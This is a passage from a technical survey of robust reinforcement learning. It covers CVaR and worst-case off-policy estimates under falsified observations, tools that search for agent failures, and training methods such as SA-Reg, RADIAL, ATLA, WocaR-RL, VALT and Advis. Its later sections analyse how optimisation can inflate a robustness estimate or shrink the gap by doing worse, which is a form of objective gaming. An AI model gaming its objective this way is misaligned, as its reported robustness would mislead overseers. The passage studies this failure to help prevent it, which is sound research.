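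The mean is 5.2 and the 20 per cent quantile is 2. The worst 20 per cent consists of the return of 0, which has probability 0.1, and 0.1 of the 0.3 probability at 2, so CVaR is $(0.1\times0+0.1\times2)/0.2=1$. The CVaR formula that Chandak and colleagues print counts all of the probability at the quantile. Here it gives 3, which is impossible because the average of the worst 20 per cent cannot exceed the quantile. The discrepancy is negligible when every trajectory has a small share of the probability, but when a few trajectories have large weights, the calculation must count only the part of the probability at the quantile that falls within the worst 20 per cent.

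If the trajectory with a return of 0 has a weight of 3 instead of 0.5, its estimated probability rises to 0.6 and CVaR falls from 1 to 0. The ordinary estimate of the mean stays at 5.2, because the larger weight multiplies a return of 0. The probabilities now add up to 1.5. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects this and lowers the mean to 3.5, but CVaR is still 0. If this trajectory were missing from the log, the other four would give a CVaR of 2. A single trajectory can therefore determine the CVaR estimate. This is a particular problem for attacked policies, where the lowest returns tend to have the largest weights.

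### A confidence band for the distribution

To measure this uncertainty, Chandak and colleagues build a band that contains the entire true distribution function with a chosen probability. They pick several return levels, called key points. At a key point $\kappa$, $F(\kappa)$ is the mean of $w\,\mathbf 1\{G\le\kappa\}$, so any valid confidence interval for a mean can be used to bound it. They use one designed for the heavy tails of importance weights. If the band may fail 5 per cent of the time and there are five key points, each interval may fail 1 per cent of the time.

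Because a distribution function never decreases, the intervals at the key points also bound it at every other return. At any given return, the function is at least the lower limit of every key point to the left and at most the upper limit of every key point to the right. These limits form a band around the function. The upper edge of the band puts as much probability as possible on low returns, so its CVaR is a lower limit on the true CVaR.

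For example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 10, and the upper limits on the cumulative probability are 0.1 at a return of 2 and 0.5 at a return of 5. The most pessimistic distribution puts probability 0.1 at 0 and another 0.4 at 2, so the lower limit on CVaR at 20 per cent is 1. If the upper limit at 2 were 0.2 or more, the lower limit on CVaR would be 0, which adds no information because returns cannot fall below 0. A useful limit requires enough data to show that less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability lies below some return level.

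Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes treatment simulator, a recommender system and a grid world in which the agent sees only part of the state. They ran 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent and compared the results with the true values. The estimates of the mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR were accurate with enough data. The plotted distribution functions used about 95,000 samples. The guaranteed bounds on the mean were competitive with those of a specialised method, and the bounds on the variance often needed a tenth as much data as those of an earlier method. Bounds on CVaR took more data to narrow than bounds on the median. Bootstrapping, which recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the log, gave much narrower intervals but no guarantee. None of these tests involved falsified observations, so they do not show how wide the band would be for an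 attacked policy with very uneven weights.

The analyst can also widen the band to allow for a changed environment. If the new distribution function differs from the old one by at most 0.1 at every return, the analyst adds 0.1 to the band on each side. The 0.1 has to come from a source other than the log. Widening the band this much makes the lower limit on CVaR at 10 per cent uninformative, however much data there is.

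More recent work replaces trajectory weights with learned quantiles. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, train neural networks to estimate the entire return distribution and report that this requires no larger a sample than conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone. Another method requires collecting new data, so it cannot be used with a fixed log. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use a pilot model to find which parts of a random process contribute most to the uncertainty in CVaR, then direct the remaining queries to those parts.

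### CVaR as a worst-case mean

CVaR involves no attacker, but it equals the worst-case mean under a particular kind of attack. In terms of returns,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\min_\xi\,\mathbb E[\xi\,G]\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\xi\le\frac1\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \mathbb E[\xi]=1,$$

where $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each trajectory. The minimum gives the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories the largest allowed factor and all others a factor of zero. For the first driver on the dry road, multiplying the probabilities of the worst 20 per cent of trajectories by 5 gives a mean of 0.545, the CVaR calculated in the first section.

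*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow et al., 2015) connects this formula to an adversary that changes the process's transition probabilities. The adversary multiplies each probability by a factor, and the product of these factors along any trajectory may not exceed a budget $\eta$. The paper shows that the worst expected return the adversary can cause equals CVaR at the fraction $1/\eta$. Because the policy is fixed, the transition probabilities combine the randomness of the agent's actions with that of the environment, and the adversary can distort both.

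This adversary must remember more than the current state. Chow and colleagues write each factor as depending only on the previous state and the next, but their proof allows any reweighting of whole trajectories. Suppose a fair coin is tossed three times, the state is the latest toss, and the return is the number of heads. The worst four of the eight possible sequences have at most one head, so CVaR at 50 per cent, which is their mean return, is 0.75. To produce this mean, the adversary must forbid a head on the third toss after heads then tails, but allow one after two tails. It can't do this if it sees only the latest toss, which is tails in both cases. Including the return so far in the state solves the problem.

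An attacker on the observations has a budget that renews at every step, whereas Chow and colleagues' adversary has to spread one budget over the whole trajectory. The attacker can also influence only the agent's actions, so in the earlier coin-toss example no false observation can lower the expected return of 1, although CVaR at 50 per cent is 0. But false observations can cause actions that never occur otherwise. The driver who always steers when the observations are true has a CVaR of 10 at every level, even if an attack would lower the expected return to 1.89.

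CVaR gives a lower bound on the return under attack if no trajectory's importance weight exceeds $\eta$, because the attack is then one of the reweightings over which the minimum is taken. Beside the ditch, the largest weight is 3, and CVaR at one third is 1.24, which is below the worst-case return of 1.89. Over ten steps beside the grass verge, the largest weight is $3^{10}=59{,}049$. The bound is the average return over the worst 1 in 59,049 trajectories, about 3.4, although the true worst-case return is 7. Weights for normally distributed actions have no upper limit, so this argument gives no bound for the six-motor robot.

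Chow and colleagues tested whether a policy with a good CVaR also works when the map contains errors. An agent had to cross a grid with 80 obstacles. They planned one route for the lowest average cost and another for the best CVaR at 11 per cent, then moved obstacles at random to neighbouring cells. In 400 trials, the first route failed over 120 times and the second 5 times, though the second route's cost was about 4 per cent higher when it succeeded. The theorem alone doesn't explain this result, because moving an obstacle changes both the cost of entering a cell and how the trip continues.

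Their planning algorithm, which updates the risk level at every step, is flawed. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the algorithm predicts a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the problem to a gap between the algorithm's value function and the CVaR of the policy it evaluates. The worst-case formula for a fixed policy does not use this algorithm and remains correct.

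### Confidence bounds from an uncertainty set

Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, also use a worst case, but to account for the limited size of the log. For each state, they count how often each action and next state followed it. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of these frequencies. This distance is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, with each amount moved weighted by how far apart the outcomes are. The lowest and highest expected returns over the set are the ends of a confidence interval for the target policy's mean return.

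With $\pi_b$ as the behaviour policy, the lower end solves

$$v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\min_\mu\sum_{a,s'}\mu(a,s'|s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}\,v(s'),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the uncertainty set. The equation contains only single-step ratios, so the weights do not multiply along the trajectory. The theory covers finite lists of states and actions and assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state.

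The first driver beside the ditch shows the effect of the radius if we drop that last assumption. If any two different outcomes are a distance of 1 apart, the worst case moves a probability of $\rho$ from the road to the ditch, and the lower end satisfies $V=0.9+0.9\,(0.9-\rho)\,V$. With 10,000 recorded visits to each state, their formula for a 95 per cent interval gives a radius of about 0.058 and a lower end of 3.7. With a million visits, the radius is about 0.0065 and the lower end is 4.6. More data reduce the uncertainty about the mean, so the lower end approaches the nominal value of 4.74. The driver's CVaR at 20 per cent stays at 0.545 because it reflects bad luck, which more data will not remove.

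When the environment may change, Wang and colleagues keep the radius fixed. The same calculation then estimates a worst-case return over altered dynamics, and a separate confidence interval accounts for sampling error. A Wasserstein set, like a total variation set, can include transitions absent from the log.

They tested the intervals on a machine-repair problem with ten states and a healthcare problem with six. In 200 trials with 300-step trajectories, the 95 per cent intervals missed the true value too often when the log had fewer than about 200 trajectories, or roughly 60,000 transitions. This is surprising given how wide the radius is in the road example. Part of the reason may be that the behaviour policy rarely visits some states. In the test with a changed environment, the estimated worst case converged to the exact one as the log grew. However, they had tuned the radius until the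 worst case lay below the true return in the new environment, which an analyst could not do before deployment.

### Failures that the log does not contain

If no recorded trajectory fails, reweighting the trajectories cannot reveal a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that falls about once in 110,000 episodes. Suppose an attack made a fall 100 times as likely, or about one in 1,100 episodes. A log of 10,000 ordinary episodes would still have a 91 per cent chance of containing no falls, in which case the reweighted estimate of the risk under attack would be zero.

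The full training log contains falls, but mostly by earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Reweighting those episodes would require long products of ratios between very different policies. Uesato and colleagues instead use these episodes to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from an episode's initial condition, such as the shape of a track or the humanoid's starting posture. The network also receives the stage of training and the amount of exploration noise, so it can distinguish early agents from later ones. To find a failure, the program samples many initial conditions, runs the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

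They compared this with random testing and with replaying the initial conditions that had caused failures in training. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, taking the median over five agents.

| Task | Random testing | Replay of training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | Found none | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

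The median saving was a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. In computing time, including the time to train the predictor, the savings were factors of 27 and 61. Even replay, a simple method, helps a great deal on the humanoid. But it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle all the recorded cases while still failing in others.

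The predictor can also help estimate how often the agent fails. The method runs more episodes from risky initial conditions and corrects for this with importance weights. If $f(x)$ is the true failure probability for initial condition $x$, sampling in proportion to $\sqrt{f(x)}$ times the normal frequency of $x$ minimises the variance of the estimate. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as the predictor never assigns zero risk to a condition that can cause failure. To come within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95 per cent probability, the method needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These episodes are new runs of the agent, so the training log reduces the amount of testing needed but does not replace it. The tests measure failures in the ordinary environment, where no one falsifies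 the agent's observations.

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways, though not necessarily equally often. If the later agent is 1,000 times safer in every situation, the ranking of situations stays the same, and the predictions are off by a constant factor, which cancels in both uses. But if training removes the old failures and leaves or creates different ones, the predictor directs tests to the wrong situations. The estimated failure rate will then usually be too low, because the tests rarely cover the situations where the later agent fails. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

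In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) make the same assumption but search more actively. Their tool, Indago, trains a classifier on passed and failed training episodes, then repeatedly modifies a test situation to raise its predicted risk of failure. On parking, humanoid and driving tasks, it found 50 per cent more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago by also rewarding test situations that differ from one another.

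*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the assumption by running the finished parking agent on 4,547 situations from its training log. Only 91 outcomes changed, or 2 per cent, but failures were rare to begin with. The agent passed 71 of the situations it had once failed, about 60 per cent of the recorded failures. It also failed 20 that it had once passed, almost a third of its failures in the rerun. In this task, recorded failures are therefore a useful guide to where the final agent will fail, but a poor substitute for running it.

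DreamTest learns a model of the agent and its environment from individual steps in the training log, then predicts failures by simulating whole episodes in that model. With the same number of real simulator runs, its best versions found on average 29 per cent more new failures than the strongest alternative in parking, 22 per cent more for a humanoid and 79 per cent more in driving. Because the model imitates the actions in the log and does not use the finished agent's network, it may reproduce behaviour that the agent no longer shows.

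## From estimate to policy update

Most robust training methods keep the ordinary training loss and add a second term to it. For PPO, the agent's network then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \beta\,L_{\text{rob}},$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the negative of PPO's objective and $\beta$ sets how much robustness counts. The estimates in the previous sections are one source for $L_{\text{rob}}$. Several older methods do without a long-run estimate from recorded data, and their costs and blind spots explain why anyone would want one.

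### Penalising sensitivity

SA-Reg, a method from Zhang and colleagues, follows directly from their bound on the loss in value, given in the first section. The bound uses total variation distance, which is hard to compute for most distributions. They therefore penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, since the total variation distance is never more than $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. The penalty is

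$$L_{\text{SA}} = \sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

For a normal distribution whose covariance is the same in every state, the divergence is half the sum of $\delta_j^2/\sigma_j^2$, where $\delta_j$ is the shift in the mean of action coordinate $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation.

Convex relaxation gives an upper limit on the maximum, and gradient search gives a lower limit. The gradient search needs random noise to move away from the true observation, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is therefore also zero. Andam and colleagues found a bug in the original code that made the search steps very small early in training, and they say that later codebases inherited it. In their tests, one step of power iteration, a different search method, gave a better estimate than ten steps of the noisy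 gradient search.

SA-Reg needs no extra environment steps or networks, but its penalty does not depend on what happens after an action. When an attack lowers the probability of steering from 0.9 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.116 whether the road runs beside a ditch or a grass verge.

### A pessimistic one-step loss

RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, takes some account of consequences. For PPO, it replaces the current policy in the usual loss with the pessimistic probabilities $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ that Advis later borrowed:

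$$L_{\text{RADIAL}} = -\mathbb E_t\big[\min\big(\varrho_t^{\text{wc}}\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\varrho_t^{\text{wc}},1-\eta,1+\eta)\,\hat A_t\big)\big],\qquad \varrho_t^{\text{wc}}=\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Minimising this loss raises the lowest probability of each favourable action and lowers the highest probability of each unfavourable one. The full objective is $\kappa L_{\text{PPO}}+(1-\kappa)L_{\text{RADIAL}}$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Andam and colleagues report that the published code uses a different loss, which takes the minimum over the lowest, highest and nominal ratios together.

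On the road beside the ditch, the advantage is 0.53 for steering and −4.74 for drifting. With pessimistic probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected loss is $-(0.7\times0.53-0.3\times4.74)\approx1.05$. This equals the fall in value, from 4.74 to 3.68, if the attacker strikes only once. Beside the verge, the loss is 0.20. RADIAL therefore gives the two roads different losses, but it calculates advantages as if no attacks follow. Constant attack lowers the value by 2.84 beside the ditch and 2.00 beside the verge.

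For agents that score a short list of actions, Oikarinen and colleagues use another loss. Let $a$ be the action taken, $y$ any other action, and $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ the lower and upper bounds on the scores. With $d_y=\max(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y))$, the loss for one state is

$$\sum_y d_y\,\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 d_y\big).$$

An overlap between two actions' ranges matters little if the actions are almost equally good. Suppose driving straight scores 2.0 with a lower bound of 1.6, and turning right scores 0.9 with an upper bound of 1.3. The ranges do not overlap, so no attack can make the agent turn right. The loss is still $1.1\times0.25\approx0.28$, because the formula also requires a gap between the ranges of half the 1.1 difference in scores, or 0.55, and the actual gap is 0.3.

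### Training against a learned attacker

The method of training an agent and an attacker in turns, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). Let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when attacker $\nu$ alters its observations. ATLA alternates between

$$\nu\leftarrow\arg\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi\leftarrow\arg\max_\pi J(\pi,\nu),$$

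holding the other player fixed each time. Both steps use real trajectories, so the loss includes every later effect of the attack.

PA-ATLA, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the attacker's task smaller by using PA-AD, the two-step attack described earlier. The attacker picks a harmful action $\hat a$, and a gradient step looks for the observation that brings the agent's action closest to it:

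$$\hat s=\arg\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(\hat s)-\hat a\|^2.$$

On Ant, the attacker has to choose 8 numbers instead of 111.

In experiments by Nakanishi and colleagues, both methods need about twice the usual number of environment steps, with 20 million instead of 10 million on Ant. The researchers also suspect that alternation often fails to find a stable solution, because it requires carefully balancing how fast the two players learn.

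An agent may also learn to beat one particular attacker. Liang and colleagues observed that a PA-ATLA agent for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, hopped on one leg, and they suggest it may have overfit to its attacker. Their own agent lowered its body instead.

### Adding worst-case values to the policy loss

WocaR-RL replaces the second learner with the worst-case critic $\underline Q$ and uses that critic to train the policy. Liang and colleagues add the loss

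$$L_{\text{wst}}=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s_t)\,\underline Q(s_t,a),$$

which raises the probability of actions that lead to good returns even if attacks continue. In the bridge example, the narrow bridge is worth 10 without an attack and 0 with one, and the wide bridge is worth 8 and 7. If the critic's term has a weight of $\kappa$, the agent compares 10 with $8+7\kappa$. It learns to prefer the wide bridge once $\kappa$ exceeds $2/7$, or about 0.29.

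PPO learns from recorded actions rather than a sum over all possible actions. In the implementation by Andam and colleagues, the clipped objective uses $\hat A_t+\kappa\,\underline Q(s_t,a_t)$ in place of the advantage. Unlike advantages, action values do not average to zero in each state. If the worst-case values are large and positive, almost every recorded action appears favourable, and the update pushes towards making all of them more likely. The part of the value shared by all actions in a state cancels in expectation before clipping, but it adds noise in a finite batch.

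The critic's term affects which actions the agent prefers when it observes the true state. It does not directly teach the network to keep its actions stable when the observation is false. Liang and colleagues therefore add a version of the sensitivity penalty that gives more weight to dangerous states:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N w(s_t)\max_{\hat s\in B(s_t)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

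where $D$ is a distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $Q$ is the nominal action value. In the Atari game Pong, a state in which the ball is close to the agent's paddle has a high weight. On the road, the weight is 5.26 beside the ditch and 1 beside the verge. The total loss is $L_{\text{PPO}}+\kappa_{\text{wst}}L_{\text{wst}}+\kappa_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}}$.

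| Cost of the same attack | Beside the ditch | Beside the verge |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss in value, attack at every step | 2.84 | 2.00 |
| SA-Reg penalty | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| RADIAL loss | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| WocaR-RL's weighted penalty | 0.61 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues report that agents for HalfCheetah, a running robot, were more robust with the state weight than without it. Andam and colleagues say that the published code does not implement the weight, which makes it hard to know how much the weight contributed.

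### Training against a virtual attacker

VALT exposes the agent to false observations during the policy update instead of penalising its sensitivity to them. Nakanishi and colleagues first compute the soft attacker $\nu$ from the agent's own critic, as the section on worst-case critics explained, and then hold it fixed. Let $(\pi\circ\nu)(a|s)$ be the probability of action $a$ in true state $s$ when $\nu$ chooses the observation. The new policy is

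$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_\pi D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\circ\nu\,\|\,\pi^\star\circ\nu\big),\qquad \pi^\star(a|s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/c\big)}{Z(s)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the action value under attack, $c$ sets how random the agent should be, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The target policy gives exponentially more probability to actions with higher values. The update uses states from the replay buffer, so it needs no new trajectories.

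Nakanishi and colleagues prove that this update never lowers any action value against the fixed attacker. The theorem assumes that the new policy solves the minimisation in every state. A network may be unable to do this when two true states can produce the same false observation, because it must then respond identically to both. The guarantee also no longer applies once the attacker changes, and VALT computes a new attacker as the agent learns.

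Andam and colleagues describe adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE), a 2025 method by Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, as reducing the gap between the nominal return $J(\pi)$ and the return under attack $J(\pi,\nu)$. It requires two extra networks, one to estimate the counterfactual error and one to predict the reward an action would earn in states near the observed one. Andam and colleagues left ACoE out of their comparison because it had not converged after 2 million steps.

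### Three losses from one estimate

Advis needs neither an attacker nor a worst-case critic. It computes an estimate $\hat J^{\text{wc}}$ of the return under attack from reweighted trajectories and inserts it into one of three losses:

$$L_{\text{wc}}=-\hat J^{\text{wc}},\qquad L_{\text{mse}}=\big(J(\pi)-\hat J^{\text{wc}}\big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{relu}}=\max\big(0,\ J(\pi)-\hat J^{\text{wc}}\big).$$

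The first loss maximises the estimated worst-case return. The squared loss brings the nominal and worst-case returns closer together, and $L_{\text{relu}}$ penalises the agent only when the estimate is below the nominal return.

The next table compares what each method requires. The training times, which Andam and colleagues measured on HalfCheetah, are relative to ordinary PPO.

| Method | Extra environment steps | Extra networks | Training time | Includes later attacks |
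|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | None | None | 1.9 | No |
| RADIAL | None | None | 2.0 | No |
| ATLA | About double | Attacker's policy and value networks | 2.1 | Yes |
| PA-ATLA | About double | Attacker's policy and value networks | 3.9 | Yes |
| WocaR-RL | None | Worst-case critic | 2.1 | Yes |
| VALT | None | Attacker network in VALT-SOFT only | Not timed | Yes |
| ACoE | None | Two | Not timed | Yes |
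| Advis | None | None | 1.4 | Yes |

The Advis figure is for a version with a batch size close to the other methods'. The usual version of Advis ran five environments in parallel instead of two and finished faster than ordinary PPO, so part of its speed comes from the implementation.

### One Advis update, step by step

Each round of training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent plays several complete episodes with its current policy and no attack. The program records the states, actions, rewards and action probabilities.
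2. The program computes the advantage of each action and the total reward that followed it.
3. It sets the current attack budget $\varepsilon_t$ according to a schedule.
4. It draws a window of consecutive steps from the recorded episodes.
5. Convex relaxation gives bounds on the network's outputs for every observation within $\varepsilon_t$. The RADIAL formula turns these bounds into a pessimistic probability for each recorded action.
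6. The program divides each pessimistic probability by the recorded one, multiplies the ratios along the window and computes $\hat J^{\text{wc}}$.
7. It computes one of the three Advis losses, multiplies it by $\beta$ and adds the PPO loss for the same steps.
8. It calculates the gradient of the total and updates the policy network. A separate update fits PPO's value function to the recorded rewards.

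Steps 4 to 8 repeat for several passes over the same episodes before the agent collects new ones.

The per-decision estimator shows what the gradient does. For a single trajectory,

$$\nabla\hat J^{\text{wc}}=\sum_k \Big(\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^t W_t\,r_t\Big)\nabla\log\pi^{\text{wc}}_\theta(a_k|s_k).$$

Each action's pessimistic probability receives a push in proportion to the weighted rewards from that step onwards.

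Suppose a car beside the ditch steers twice and then drifts. Both steering actions have a ratio of 0.78, so the accumulated weights are 0.78 and 0.60. With rewards of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this trajectory contributes $0.78+0.9\times0.60=1.32$ to the estimate, although its recorded return is 1.9. In the gradient, the first steering action has a coefficient of 1.32 and the second has 0.54. Drifting has a coefficient of zero because no reward follows it.

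The update with $L_{\text{wc}}$ therefore raises the lowest probability of steering at any observation within the budget. An increase from 0.70 to 0.71 would raise this trajectory's contribution by about 0.03 and the true worst-case return by about 0.07. The PPO loss raises the probability of steering at the true observation and lowers that of drifting.

The pessimistic probability depends on the network's parameters through the output bounds. For a normal distribution, the gradient moves the relevant bound on the mean, and the chain rule carries this change back through each layer of the relaxation. The calculation never produces an actual false observation.

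### Why the budget starts at zero

Andam and colleagues use the gradual budget schedule described earlier for every method they compare. On HalfCheetah, where the full budget is 0.15, a linear increase would give a budget of 0.075 after 750,000 of the 2 million training steps.

When the budget is zero, the output bounds equal the network's output, so on the first pass every Advis ratio is 1 and the estimate equals the average recorded return. $L_{\text{wc}}$ then only adds to the incentive for higher nominal returns, and the gap losses are zero. As the budget grows, the agent already has a working policy and has to preserve it under slightly stronger attacks each time. If training started with the full budget, an untrained network's ratios could fall to zero or become enormous.

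Andam and colleagues also use the schedule in ATLA, which has no importance weights. The attacker learns with the full budget, but the attacks in the agent's training data gradually grow in size. They say this gradual increase is important for the agent to converge. An agent whose observations are badly wrong early in training may never earn enough reward to learn the task.

A policy that resists attacks also makes its own estimate less noisy. For an attack that shifts the mean by a constant amount, the mean squared importance weight over $T$ steps from the section on importance weights can be written as

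$$\mathbb E[W_{T-1}^2]=\exp\big(2\,T\,D_{\text{KL}}\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the same divergence that SA-Reg penalises, so a less sensitive policy has less variable weights. If the shift in the mean is proportional to the attack budget, the noise stays constant when the budget doubles and the network becomes half as sensitive. The constructed Advis weights do not follow this formula exactly, but they too approach 1 as the bounds narrow.

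Training also tightens the bounds. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that relaxation can be very loose for an ordinary image classifier but give much stronger guarantees for one trained with the bounds in its loss. The same effect would make Advis's pessimistic probabilities less exaggerated as training goes on.

A fall in exploration noise can undo this improvement. If training halves the standard deviation of the actions while the shifts stay the same, the exponent quadruples.

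### Choosing the attack strength state by state

A schedule changes the budget over time but applies the same budget to every state. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any fixed strength will be too harsh in some states and too mild in others. If the only route to a goal crosses a narrow bridge, a strong attack there makes the task impossible and the agent learns nothing from it, while the same attack in an open field may be harmless.

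They limit the attack by what a good agent could still achieve. Let $Q_0(s,a)$ be the best possible action value without an attack, $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ the best value under the strongest allowed attack, and $Q_\xi(s,a)$ the best value under attack $\xi$. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if

$$Q_\xi(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\min}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q_0(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)\big].$$

For example, if the value is 10 without an attack and 2 under the strongest attack, an attack with $\alpha=0.6$ must leave a value of at least 6.8 achievable.

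$\alpha$ also affects which risks are worth taking. If the attacks use their full allowance, the agent prefers a safer option when its gain under the strongest attack exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its loss in nominal value. The wide bridge lowers the nominal value by 2 and raises the value under attack by 7, so the agent chooses it for any $\alpha$ below about 0.78. WocaR-RL makes the same trade-off, with the boundary at a critic weight of $2/7$.

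In practice, Schott and colleagues do not know the best possible values, so they train critics to predict the return of a slowly updated copy of the agent at different attack strengths. In each state, the program tests 40 strengths and finds the largest one that meets the condition. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below this limit, so that the critics are also trained on other strengths.

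Schott and colleagues fine-tuned an agent for HalfCheetah over 30 million steps, with three random seeds per setting. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well mainly against attacks of that strength. Training at random strengths made agents robust to a wider range of attacks, but the adaptive method did better at every tested strength and without attacks. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. These results come from a single robot. The method also trains on trajectories with altered observations, so it still requires running the agent under attack.

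### Raising the estimate without becoming more robust

An estimate can be accurate enough to evaluate a fixed policy but misleading as a training objective, because optimisation favours changes that exploit the estimate's errors. Advis's pessimistic probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and their total depends on the network's sensitivity.

The earlier agent earns 1 at every step whatever it does, so its true worst-case return over 100 steps is always 100. If an attack can move the mean of its action by half a standard deviation in either direction, the expected per-decision estimate is about 154. With a full standard deviation, the probabilities add up to 1.058 and the estimate is about 4,900. Maximising this estimate would make the network *more* sensitive to false observations. Truncating the weights limits the error but also removes the gradient from any weight that reaches the limit.

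The weighted estimators avoid this error in scale, but they can still overfit a batch. Suppose two trajectories have the same expected return, but one happened to earn 10 and the other 0. With equal weights, the estimate is 5. If the update makes the first weight three times as large as the second, the estimate rises to 7.5, although the difference was only luck. Repeated passes over the same batch give the network more chances to favor lucky trajectories. PPO's clipping limits the incentive to change nominal probabilities, but Advis does not apply the same clipping to its products of pessimistic ratios. Estimating the return again on new trajectories would reveal the error.

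Increasing exploration noise is another shortcut. Doubling the standard deviation of the actions cuts SA-Reg's penalty to a quarter and moves the Advis ratios closer to 1, even if the network's mean output reacts to attacks exactly as before. An agent that acts without noise in tests would gain nothing from this. The PPO loss discourages the added noise to the extent that noisier actions earn less reward in training.

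Methods with critics have a related weakness, because training pushes the policy toward actions with high predicted values, and some of those predictions are too high. According to Schott and colleagues, when a critic falls behind a changing policy, the chosen attacks may shrink to nothing or jump to full strength, and the agent may lose its robustness or even its ability to do the task. They keep updating the critics throughout training to prevent this.

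### Closing the gap by doing worse

The gap between the nominal and worst-case returns can shrink because the worst-case return rises or because the nominal return falls. A driver who always drifts earns 0 with or without an attack, so the gap is 0. A driver who steers with probability 0.9 has a gap of 2.84, so comparing the two by gap alone would favor the one who always drifts.

The PPO loss is supposed to prevent this. If it acts like the negative of the nominal return, the total with $L_{\text{relu}}$ is

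$$-J(\pi)+\beta\big(J(\pi)-\hat J^{\text{wc}}\big)=-(1-\beta)\,J(\pi)-\beta\,\hat J^{\text{wc}}$$

whenever the gap is positive. With $\beta$ below 1, a higher nominal return still improves the total. At 1 it has no effect, and above 1 it makes the total worse. Andam and colleagues searched over values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1.5. The squared loss is riskier because it grows faster than the gap. With $\beta=1$ and exact estimates, the driver who usually steers has a total of $-4.74+2.84^2\approx3.3$, and the one who always drifts has a total of 0. PPO's actual loss uses advantages on a different scale from returns, so these thresholds do not carry over directly.

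The gradients of these losses depend on whether the program differentiates $J(\pi)$, which Andam and colleagues' formulas and pseudocode do not specify. If $J(\pi)$ is an average of recorded returns, it is a constant, and the gradient cannot lower it directly. $L_{\text{wc}}$ and $L_{\text{relu}}$ then have the same gradient whenever the estimate is below the nominal return, and the gradient of $L_{\text{mse}}$ is that gradient multiplied by twice the gap between the two returns. The losses differ in direction only when the estimate exceeds the nominal return. In that range, $L_{\text{wc}}$ still raises the estimate, $L_{\text{relu}}$ has no effect, and $L_{\text{mse}}$ lowers the estimate, which may train the agent to do worse under attack.

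Andam and colleagues trained agents with each loss on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d and compared the agents' average returns under the strongest attackers. No loss was best on all three robots, so they recommend choosing the loss separately for each environment. In their main results, their method had a low nominal score on Hopper, about 2,600 compared with 3,100 to 3,600 for the other five methods, but the results do not show whether a gap loss caused this.

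Tuning the loss requires some of the computation that Advis avoids during training. To choose an agent, Andam and colleagues discarded candidates with poor nominal returns, tested the rest against 20 learned attackers, and then tested those that passed against the full set.

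## Tests against trained attackers

Estimates from ordinary trajectories predict the effect of attacks that nobody has carried out. To test an agent's robustness, researchers train attackers against it after its training has ended and record how much each one lowers the agent's total undiscounted reward per episode. These tests are slow, but they do not rely on the importance weights, output bounds or critics used to compute the estimates.

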